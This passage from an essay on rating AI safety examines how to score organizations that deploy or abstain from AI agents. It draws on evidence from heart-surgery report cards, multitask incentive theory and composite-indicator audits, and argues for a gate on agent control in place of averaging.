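A model answering trivia has nothing at stake but points, and an answer key settles each question immediately. A company also earns money from deployment, while much of the harm may fall on other people. If an agent pays a fraudster out of a customer's account, the customer may bear the loss. Suppose deploying is worth as much to the company as *m* points, whatever happens to anyone else. It then deploys when

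*p* > (*a* + *L* − *m*) / (1 + *L*).

With *L* = 3 and *a* = 0, the threshold falls from 75% to 50% if *m* is 1, and disappears if *m* is 3. If the rating has little influence on sales, the rater can't do much about this by adjusting *a* and *L*.

Outcomes also arrive late. Suppose that only a share *q* of harmful deployments come to light before the rater publishes, and that the rater counts the others as safe. Leaving profit aside, the condition becomes

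*p* > 1 − (1 − *a*) / (*q*(1 + *L*)).

| Share of harm known in time (*q*) | Confidence needed to deploy, with *L* = 3 and *a* = 0 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 25% | Any chance above 0% |

If only a quarter of the harm comes to light in time to be scored, a penalty of 3 points deters nobody. To restore the 75% threshold, the rater would have to raise the penalty to 15 points or give 0.75 points for abstaining. It would be better to subtract points for missing safeguards as soon as the company deploys, since the rater can check for safeguards without waiting for an accident.

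The value of *p* is also open to dispute. A researcher can compare a model's confidence with its results on a thousand questions, but a company makes only a few major deployments a year, so nobody can tell from its record whether its "90% confident" means 90% or 60%. With *L* = 3, a company that believes *p* is 90% expects an average score of 0.6, but if *p* is really 60%, its average is −0.6. The company also has a commercial reason to believe the higher figure, so an outside assessor should review its evidence.

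The penalty varies with the use. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's weight limit. For a possible catastrophe, the penalty might be 999, which makes the threshold 99.9%. Hardly anyone can estimate a probability that precisely, so for such uses, requiring specific safeguards before deployment is more practical than a calculation.

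Finally, a company can delay deployment. If more testing would raise its confidence from 70% to 90%, its average score for deploying would rise from −0.2 to 0.6, so it should wait unless the delay has serious drawbacks. The rater should therefore treat credit for abstaining as temporary and make sure a company doesn't lose by deploying once it has the safeguards.

### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

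The best evidence on the opposite error, too much caution, comes from heart surgery. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for bypass operations in December 1990 and added individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania published both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so in principle surgeons wouldn't look worse for accepting difficult cases.

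But surgeons can see things about a patient that aren't in the state's database. They also perform so few operations that two or three unlucky deaths can ruin their ranking, while turning a patient away never counts as a death.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared the two states with the rest of the country from 1987 to 1994, using records of about 1.8 million heart attacks and nearly a million bypass patients among elderly people on Medicare, the public insurance program. Surgeons can choose whom to operate on, but people having a heart attack usually go straight to a hospital, so report cards shouldn't change who is in that group. If the bypass group became healthier and the heart attack group didn't, surgeons were probably choosing healthier patients.

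The researchers found just that. In the table, "sicker" patients are those who had been hospitalized in the year before their heart attack.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of the report cards |
|---|---|
| Severity of bypass patients' earlier illness | Down 3.7–5.3% |
| Bypass surgery within a year of a heart attack | Up 0.6–0.9 percentage points from 13.1%, all among healthier patients |
| Angioplasty for sicker patients | Down 1.5–1.7 points from 8.8% |
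| Return to the hospital with heart failure, sicker patients | Up about 2.3 points from 9.4% |
| Another heart attack, sicker patients | Up about 0.5 points from 5.5% |
| Death within a year, sicker patients | Up 0.8 points in one version of the analysis, no clear change in the other |

Angioplasty, which opens an artery without major surgery, wasn't on the report cards. Hospitals seem to have become more cautious about invasive treatment for sick patients in general. Average hospital spending per heart attack patient also rose by about 4%, though the increase was smaller and not statistically significant when the researchers compared the two states with only three of their neighbors.

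Other researchers disagree. Hannan and colleagues in 1994, and Peterson and colleagues in 1998, credited New York's report cards with large improvements in care because deaths among bypass patients had fallen. Dranove and colleagues also found a fall, of about one percentage point, but they attribute it to surgeons operating on healthier people. In a survey they cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates. Dranove and colleagues' explanation is more convincing because the earlier studies covered only patients who had the operation, so they couldn't measure what happened to those who didn't.

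Their verdict that the report cards did more harm than good is less certain. The data cover at most the first four years, and poor surgeons might later have improved or quit. Some patients benefited even in that period, because severely ill patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals. Healthcare Economist's blog post *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) is more favorable, citing the 2003 paper and a 2012 study by Chen and Meinecke as evidence that publishing results leads to both patient selection and better care.

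A rating that scores only the AI systems in use encourages the same behavior. A company with a cancer-screening tool and a parking app can improve its average score by withdrawing the screening tool, which is riskier but much more valuable.

Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting on everyone who has an illness, not just those who get an operation. California and Wisconsin did this, and the researchers found no robust sign of patient selection. Heart failure among heart attack patients fell by 0.6 points. This is weak support, since those states used less detailed data and the researchers had expected their report cards to have little effect on anyone. But the idea transfers well to AI agents. A rater could count how many of a hospital's referral letters go astray and how long each one takes, whether an agent or a clerk sorts them. A hospital that bans agents would then be scored on how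 well it handles its letters, rather than getting a zero or automatic credit.

### Rewarding only what a rater can measure

The surgeons responded to a measure that covered only part of their work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows mathematically that in such cases it can be best not to reward the measured part at all.

One of their examples is a contractor remodeling a house. The homeowner can easily check whether the contractor finishes on time, but not whether the work is careful. The contractor has limited attention to divide between speed and care, is willing to do some work for fixed pay, and doesn't mind which task gets the attention. If the homeowner offers any bonus for punctuality, the contractor earns more by shifting all of that attention to speed. If a house built without care is worthless, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus,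 even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk.

That case is extreme because the contractor switches completely. In a milder version, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which tests measure, and higher-order thinking, which they don't. If the teacher does some of both, the best bonus for teaching basic skills is proportional to

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂.

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking, respectively. *C*₁₂ is how much effort on one task adds to the cost of further effort on the other, and *C*₂₂ is how fast the cost of further effort on thinking rises as the teacher spends more effort on it. The bonus should be smaller, or even negative, when the tasks compete for time (*C*₁₂ is positive), and larger when effort on one makes the other easier (*C*₁₂ is negative). The full formula reduces the bonus further if the test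 is noisy and the teacher dislikes risk.

Raters can easily check whether meeting minutes record a decision to abstain, but they will struggle to assess the quality of the judgment behind it. If minutes earn large rewards, organizations will produce more of them, and managers may spend less time on the judgment. Points for blocking agents on the network are safer, because the work that earns them also keeps agents out.

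Holmstrom and Milgrom also note that employers who can't measure performance well often restrict what workers may do. A gate serves the same purpose in a rating. If the rater has neither a gate nor a good measure, it can publish the facts about a withheld model without giving points for them, which is the closest equivalent to a fixed wage. The comparison with employment is limited, since a rater doesn't pay the company and can't reorganize its work.

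### What abstaining costs, and where to count it

Surgeons' caution harmed the patients they turned away. Declining to use AI can also harm people, but only some of the resulting losses belong in a safety score.

| Cost of abstaining | Where to count it |
|---|---|
| Staff use unapproved tools | The safety score |
| People lose protection from harm | The safety score |
| Service is slower or more expensive | A separate measure of benefit |
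| Less careful competitors gain customers | A written comment, without points |

Unapproved use belongs in the safety score because the harm comes from the organization's own work. The arithmetic supports Microsoft's warning about "shadow AI." Suppose a ban stops 80% of the use of agents, and the other 20% continues on personal accounts, with a 50% chance of a safe result. With *L* = 3, that hidden use averages −1, so the ban averages −0.2 instead of zero. A hospital that is 72% confident in a supervised agent would average −0.12 by deploying it, slightly better than keeping the poorly enforced ban. Enforcing the ban properly would be better than either. The rater should therefore reduce the credit for abstention according to how much use continues. Measuring that use requires a network check and an anonymous staff survey.

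Lost benefits are harder to place. A bank that switches off fraud detection should lose safety points unless it replaces the protection. If the hospital merely takes longer to schedule routine appointments, patients are worse off but mostly not in danger. (A delay that lets a cancer grow is a safety matter.)

In the formula, the 1 point for a safe deployment combines the absence of harm with a benefit. If a score counts only harm, a safe deployment and a well-enforced abstention are equal, so *a* is 1 and no deployment can beat abstaining. Such a score measures risk accurately but is a poor guide to whether to deploy, so the rater should publish a measure of benefit beside it. That measure should be something like shorter waiting times, because a measure of adoption would give points for agents that help nobody. General items, such as staff training, still keep an idle organization from getting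 a top safety score. But publishing two scores works only if buyers read both, because a buyer who looks at safety alone will favor inaction.

Competition is the most common excuse for deploying and the hardest to check. Suppose a careful company is 70% confident in its product, so deployment averages −0.2 with *L* = 3. If it withdraws and half its customers move to a rival whose product is safe only 50% of the time, the result averages −0.5, which is worse than deploying. If only a tenth of them move, the average is −0.1 and withdrawing was right. Whether the company should withdraw therefore depends on how many customers would leave and where they would go.

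The customers may also go somewhere better. In New York and Pennsylvania, many of the sickest heart patients ended up at teaching hospitals, and Dranove and colleagues treat teaching status as a sign of higher quality. If a company says it must deploy because a careless rival would otherwise take its customers, it should name the rival and estimate how many customers would leave. The rater can publish the estimate without giving points for it and, if the company later withdraws, compare it with what happened.

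## Building the scheme and testing it on invented organizations

A rater should settle the scoring rules before scoring any real company, because once the results are in, everyone can see which companies each rule favors. To test a draft rule, the rater can invent two organizations that are identical except that one runs AI agents and the other doesn't, score both, and check whether the ranking makes sense.

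### Writing the rules in order

The rater starts by stating in one sentence what the result measures. For a safety rating, that could be "how well the organization controls the harm that its own use of AI could cause." This definition excludes the number of agents in use, shorter waiting times and guesses about rivals, all of which the rater can publish elsewhere. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre to combining many measures into one number, also starts with the concept and calls getting it right the main challenge.

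Next, the rater marks the conditional items and gives each a trigger, the fact that makes it apply. For the items on payments, the trigger could be "software can make or change a payment without a person." B Lab, a nonprofit that certifies companies for social and environmental conduct, uses such triggers. Each company fills in a risk profile, which determines how many additional requirements it must meet. B Lab exempts the smallest companies because it considers them less risky. Exempting small firms would be a poor rule for agents, since a firm of three people can run an agent that moves millions of dollars.

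The rater then records one of four states for each capability, separately for use by staff and use by customers.

| State | What the rater found | Treatment of the conditional items |
|---|---|---|
| Used | The capability is on for someone in the group | Score each item |
| Declined with proof | Documents and a live test show that it is off | Inapplicable |
| Declined without proof | The organization says it is off but shows no evidence when asked | Not met |
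| Unassessed | The rater hasn't looked, or had no way to | Publish a range |

The last two are easy to confuse. The next version of *AgentStripes* will separate them in a similar way. If the judges never saw the relevant file, the gate stays undecided, but if a search of the whole release finds no safeguard, the agent fails.

An organization that can't afford agents hasn't declined them, but if it proves that none are running, its agent items are just as inapplicable. The state should also cover the whole rating period, because otherwise a company could switch its agents off for the week of the assessment.

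The rater scores the general safeguards, such as rules for personal devices and suppliers' software, for everyone.

After that, the rater chooses how the conditional items enter the result, which is the hard part and the reason for the tests below.

The last step is to publish the reasons. Each result should appear with the recorded state, the kind of evidence behind it and the result's expiry date. AgentStripes has some good rules for this. A result lapses when the developer releases a new version, and an assessor must repeat any assessment older than twelve months before anyone reuses it. The developer can dispute any rating, and the report includes the dispute and the assessor's reply. A record of disputes would be especially useful for abstainers, who will often disagree with the rater about whether an item applies.

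### Five tests for a draft rule

1. Switching a capability off never lowers the safety result.
2. An immature deployer never outranks an otherwise identical organization that has proved its abstention.
3. An organization that deploys with adequate control never scores below an otherwise identical abstainer.
4. An unproved claim of abstention earns no credit.
5. Abstaining does not make up for weak general safeguards.

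The first test assumes that the organization keeps its other safeguards and loses no protection. A bank that switched off fraud detection wouldn't meet that condition. The first test can also conflict with the fourth, because on the day a company shuts down its agents, the rater hasn't yet confirmed the shutdown and the company has only an unproved claim. The simplest solution is to keep the old result until the rater has checked, with a deadline of perhaps a month.

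The third test requires a definition of "adequate." In what follows, it means meeting at least 80% of the agent items that apply.

### Five organizations under three rules

The rubric still has ten general items and ten agent items. Seven of the agent items now concern agents that staff use, and three concern agents that customers use. All five organizations meet eight of the general items.

The proved abstainer has no agents and can show it. The unproved abstainer says it has no agents but gives no evidence. The immature deployer meets four of the ten agent items, and the mature deployer meets nine. The internal deployer is a developer that lets its own staff use its agents and has proved that no customer can use them. Only seven of the ten agent items apply to it, and it meets five.

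| Organization | Zero for inapplicable items | Exclusion | Counting as met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved abstainer | 40% | 80% | 90% |
| Unproved abstainer | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Immature deployer | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Internal deployer | 65% | 76% | 80% |
| Mature deployer | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The unproved abstainer gets 40% under every rule because the rater records its agent items as not met. A rater who accepted its claim without proof would give it the same scores as the proved abstainer.

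The internal deployer would gain from a similar mistake. If the rater accepted "we have released no agents" as abstention, the deployer's score under exclusion would rise from 76% to 80%. The gain would be larger if the deployer met only two of its seven agent items, because its score would then rise from 59% to 80%.

The zero rule fails the first two tests. The mature deployer would lose 45 points by switching off its agents, and the immature deployer scores 20 points more than the proved abstainer. The counting-as-met rule passes both tests but fails the third, because the mature deployer scores five points less than the abstainer. It also fails the fifth, because it gives 50% to an abstainer with no general safeguards.

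Exclusion fails the first test by five points, for the reason given earlier, and passes the others. These results overstate its merits, because they depend on how many general items the organizations meet. *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index* (Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues, 2025) points out that leaving a value out of an average has the same effect as filling it in with the average of the remaining values, which it calls "shadow" imputation. For the proved abstainer, excluding the agent items amounts to assuming that a company that meets 80% of the general items would also meet 80% of the agent items.

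There is little reason to believe that. If all the organizations met only five general items, the abstainer would get 50%, and an immature deployer with six of the ten agent items would get 55%. If they all met ten general items, the abstainer would get 100% and the mature deployer 95%. So exclusion can fail the second test or the third, depending on things like how well a company trains its staff.

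### Why no average can pass

All three rules give the proved abstainer some credit *v* for each agent item. Under the zero rule *v* is 0, under exclusion it equals the share of general items met, and under counting as met it is 1. Let *h* be the share of agent items that a deployer meets. With eight general items each, the scores are

abstainer: (8 + 10*v*) / 20

deployer: (8 + 10*h*) / 20.

To pass the first test, *v* must be at least as large as *h* for every deployer, since any of them might switch off its agents. To pass the third, *v* must be no larger than *h* for any deployer with adequate control. If one deployer with adequate control meets eight agent items and another meets nine, the first test requires *v* to be at least 0.9 and the third requires it to be at most 0.8, so no value of *v* passes both.

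Changing the weights doesn't help unless the agent items get no weight at all. A geometric average, which multiplies the parts, doesn't help either. The OECD handbook recommends it to a rater who wants strength in one area to make up less for weakness in another. If the rater takes the square root of the general share times the agent share, the mature deployer gets 85% and an abstainer with full credit gets 89%, so the scheme still fails the third test. Combined with the zero rule, the geometric average gives the abstainer 0% and the immature deployer 57%.

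The same argument rules out any formula in which one more agent safeguard always raises the total, because the abstainer would have to score at least as high as the best deployer but no higher than the weakest adequate one.

If a rater avoided this problem by letting a company that switches off its agents keep its old score, two organizations with no agents and the same general safeguards could get different scores. An organization that had never used agents would have no old score to keep.

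The total therefore has to stop rising once control is adequate. One way to do this is to cap the credit, so that eight agent items earn all ten points and an organization that proves it abstains also gets all ten. This passes the first three tests but, like counting items as met, still fails the fifth.

### A gate that abstainers and careful deployers can both pass

A better solution is to average only the general items and use agent control as a gate. An organization passes the gate if it proves that it has no agents, or if it meets at least 80% of the agent items that apply to it. If it fails, the rater caps its score at 50%.

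| Organization | Agent control | Gate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved abstainer | Proved absent | Pass | 80% |
| Mature deployer | 9 of 10 (90%) | Pass | 80% |
| Internal deployer | 5 of 7 (71%) | Fail | 50% |
| Immature deployer | 4 of 10 (40%) | Fail | 50% |
| Unproved abstainer | No evidence | Fail | 50% |

The mature deployer can switch off its agents and stay at 80%. The immature deployer can reach 80% by switching off its agents or by adding four safeguards, so the rating doesn't favor either option. An abstainer that met only two general items would get 20%.

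The gate described near the beginning failed because the rater still scored the abstainer's blank answers as zeros. A gate works only if the rater also excludes those items from the score.

These five organizations are only a few of the possible cases. With ten general items and ten agent items, a rater can check every combination of the two. The first test has 121 combinations, the second has 88 with immature control, and the third has 33 with adequate control.

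| Failures | Zero | Exclusion | Counting as met | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off lowers the result (of 121) | 110 | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| Immature deployer outranks its abstaining twin (of 88) | 77 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Adequate deployer scores below its abstaining twin (of 33) | 0 | 3 | 22 | 0 |
| Score of an abstainer with no general safeguards | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

The counts don't predict how often each failure would occur in practice, since real companies won't be spread evenly over the combinations. But the gate has no failures, however the companies are spread. All four rules pass the fourth test as long as the rater requires proof.

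One weakness of the cap is that it doesn't lower a general score that is already 50% or less. For example, an immature deployer that meets four general items ties with its abstaining twin at 40%. A rater who wants to separate their scores can halve the score of any organization that fails, which would put the deployer at 20%.

B Lab recently made a comparable change. According to Linklaters' *B Lab updates B Corp certification requirements and makes significant changes*, a company used to need 80 of 200 points across five areas, with no minimum per area. If each area had been worth 40 points, a company could have passed with full marks in two and nothing in the other three. Under the new standards, it has to meet requirements in all seven of B Lab's topics, including climate and fair work.

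### What the gate costs

Choosing the threshold requires judgment. B Lab also bars companies that earn too much from harmful industries. It initially proposed letting marketing firms earn up to 5% of their revenue from fossil fuel clients, then lowered the limit to 1% in its final standards after consultation. Both limits are defensible, but a firm at 3% would qualify only under the first. In AgentStripes, moving the safety gate by a single rating point would change 13 of 30 levels, while random changes to the weights and evidence credits changed at most one level.

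In the five-organization example, lowering the threshold from 80% to 70% would raise the internal deployer's score from 50% to 80%. A rater can use the earlier comparison of harm and benefit to judge how sure a company should be before it deploys, but can't convert it directly into a number of checklist items. The best a rater can do is set the threshold in advance, explain it and show which results would change if it were slightly higher or lower.

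Small differences near the threshold matter too much. In the original average, each agent item added five points. With the gate, the eighth item adds 30 points for a company with 80% on general safeguards, and the ninth adds nothing.

Raters also make mistakes. Suppose a rater misjudges each item one time in ten, in either direction, and the mistakes are independent.

| Agent items the company really meets | Chance of passing at 8 of 10 |
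|---|---|
| 4 | Less than 0.1% |
| 7 | 14% |
| 8 | 50% |
| 9 | 79% |
| 10 | 93% |

The immature deployer rarely passes the gate, but a company with exactly eight safeguards passes about half the time, and even the mature deployer fails about one time in five. If the rating had a separate gate for each of three capabilities, a company that met nine of the ten items for each would pass all three only half the time.

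Experience with AgentStripes suggests that such errors come more from the selection of evidence than from the judges. A second panel judging the same material assigned the same level in 27 of 30 cases, but a different panel judging a different selection of material did so in only 11 of 22. A rater should therefore require a fixed list of documents and tests from every company, and have a second assessor check any company within one item of the threshold, on either side.

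A simple count also lets a company choose which two safeguards to skip, and one of them could be the off switch. The rater can make a few items compulsory, such as the off switch and approval of payments, and apply the 80% rule to the rest. That makes the gate stricter, but failing a company for having no off switch is easier to explain than failing it for having seven safeguards instead of eight.

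Finally, a gate gives companies no reason to improve once they have passed. B Lab considered an "exceeds" category for companies that went beyond its requirements but left it out of the new standards, and its FAQ includes a question from a former top scorer that no longer has a score. A rater of AI companies could publish the number of agent safeguards beside the result, without adding it to the score. Turning that number into a higher grade would be a mistake, because abstainers couldn't earn it and the scheme would fail the first test again.

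### Checking how much the rules matter

Even with a gate, the rater has to choose weights for the general items and decide how to treat missing evidence. The OECD handbook calls weights "essentially value judgements" and recommends varying all such choices at once, in thousands of random combinations, to see how far the ranks move. The handbook applies this method to 23 countries in a United Nations index of technology. The formula for combining the indicators affected the ranks most. The Netherlands ranked anywhere from 6th to 16th, depending on the formula and the method of setting weights.

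The Joint Research Centre runs this kind of check every year on the Global Innovation Index, which ranks 139 economies on 78 indicators. Lagüera González and colleagues recalculated the 2025 ranking 5,000 times, varying the weights, the averaging method and the way they filled gaps in the data. They published the range that contained the middle 90% of each economy's ranks. For 85 economies the range was less than ten places wide. For seven it was more than 20, and for Brunei, which officially came 88th, it was 33.

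Most of the economies that were sensitive to how gaps in the data were treated had many gaps. Abstainers would have the same problem in an AI rating, because they leave the most items blank. In the example, the proved abstainer moves from joint last under the zero rule to first when the rater counts its items as met.

A common summary of these checks, the average shift in rank, could easily hide this. It is

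(1 / *M*) × Σ |old rank − new rank|,

where *M* is the number of organizations. Suppose that in a rating of 100 companies, a new rule moves the only abstainer from 90th to 30th. Sixty other companies each drop one place, so the average shift is (60 + 60) / 100, or 1.2 places. A rater who saw only that figure would conclude that the rule hardly mattered. The rater should report the shift for abstainers separately and also count how many of the simulated rankings fail each of the five tests.

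Two of the index's methods would be harmful if a rater copied them without thinking. The first is the minimum data requirement. Since 2016 an economy has needed data for at least 66% of the indicators in each half of the index, which greatly reduced the number of unreliable ranks. In an AI rating, the same rule would drop the proved abstainer, which has answers to only ten of the twenty items. The rater should count "declined with proof" as an answer.

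The second is filling gaps with estimates. In some of the simulations, the auditors replaced an economy's missing value with the average of the ten most similar economies. That is a fair way to test the effect of an unassessed item, because the true value exists and the rater doesn't know it. But a company without agents has no true value to estimate. If its ten closest peers controlled their agents badly, it would get a bad score for agents it doesn't have.

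### Publishing separate scores and no total

A rater can avoid the gate's abrupt cutoff by publishing the general score and the agent findings side by side. All five organizations would show 80% for general safeguards. For agents, the entries would be "proved absent," "no evidence," 4 of 10, 5 of 7 and 9 of 10. No organization would rank above another overall, so the first three tests would have no ranking to check, and a good result in one column couldn't hide a bad one in the other. The OECD handbook lists hiding serious failings among the dangers of a single total.

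The World Bank chose this approach after it scrapped its *Doing Business* report in 2021. The report ranked countries by how easy they made it to run a company, and an independent investigation found that senior leaders had pressured staff to alter data in China's favor. Lawder reported for Reuters that the replacement, *Business Ready*, has three separate measures, covering regulation, public services and how efficiently things work in practice.

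In Site Selection's *New World Bank Business Ready Rankings Offer a More Transparent Version*, a member of the Business Ready project says that separate scores help a country see what to improve, and that the design is meant to avoid rankings that encourage unhealthy competition. The interviewer admits to a "persistant American need for a final score with a winner," and the word "rankings" still appears in the headline.

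Many buyers of AI will feel the same need. If the rater doesn't provide a total, a purchasing department may calculate its own, and if it counts "proved absent" as zero, it brings back the zero rule. A gate at least lets the rater control how abstention counts. But the Chinese case is a warning about any prominent result that depends on a few disputed points, and a company one safeguard short of a gate has a strong incentive to pressure the assessor.

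The choice depends mostly on what readers will do with the result. A buyer with a minimum standard needs a yes or a no, which the gate gives without penalizing restraint. An investor or a company's managers will learn more from the separate scores. A rater can publish both, with the gate's result first and the two columns beneath it. The rater should always write an abstainer's entry in words, never as a dash or an empty cell, and should tell readers in the notes not to convert it into a number.
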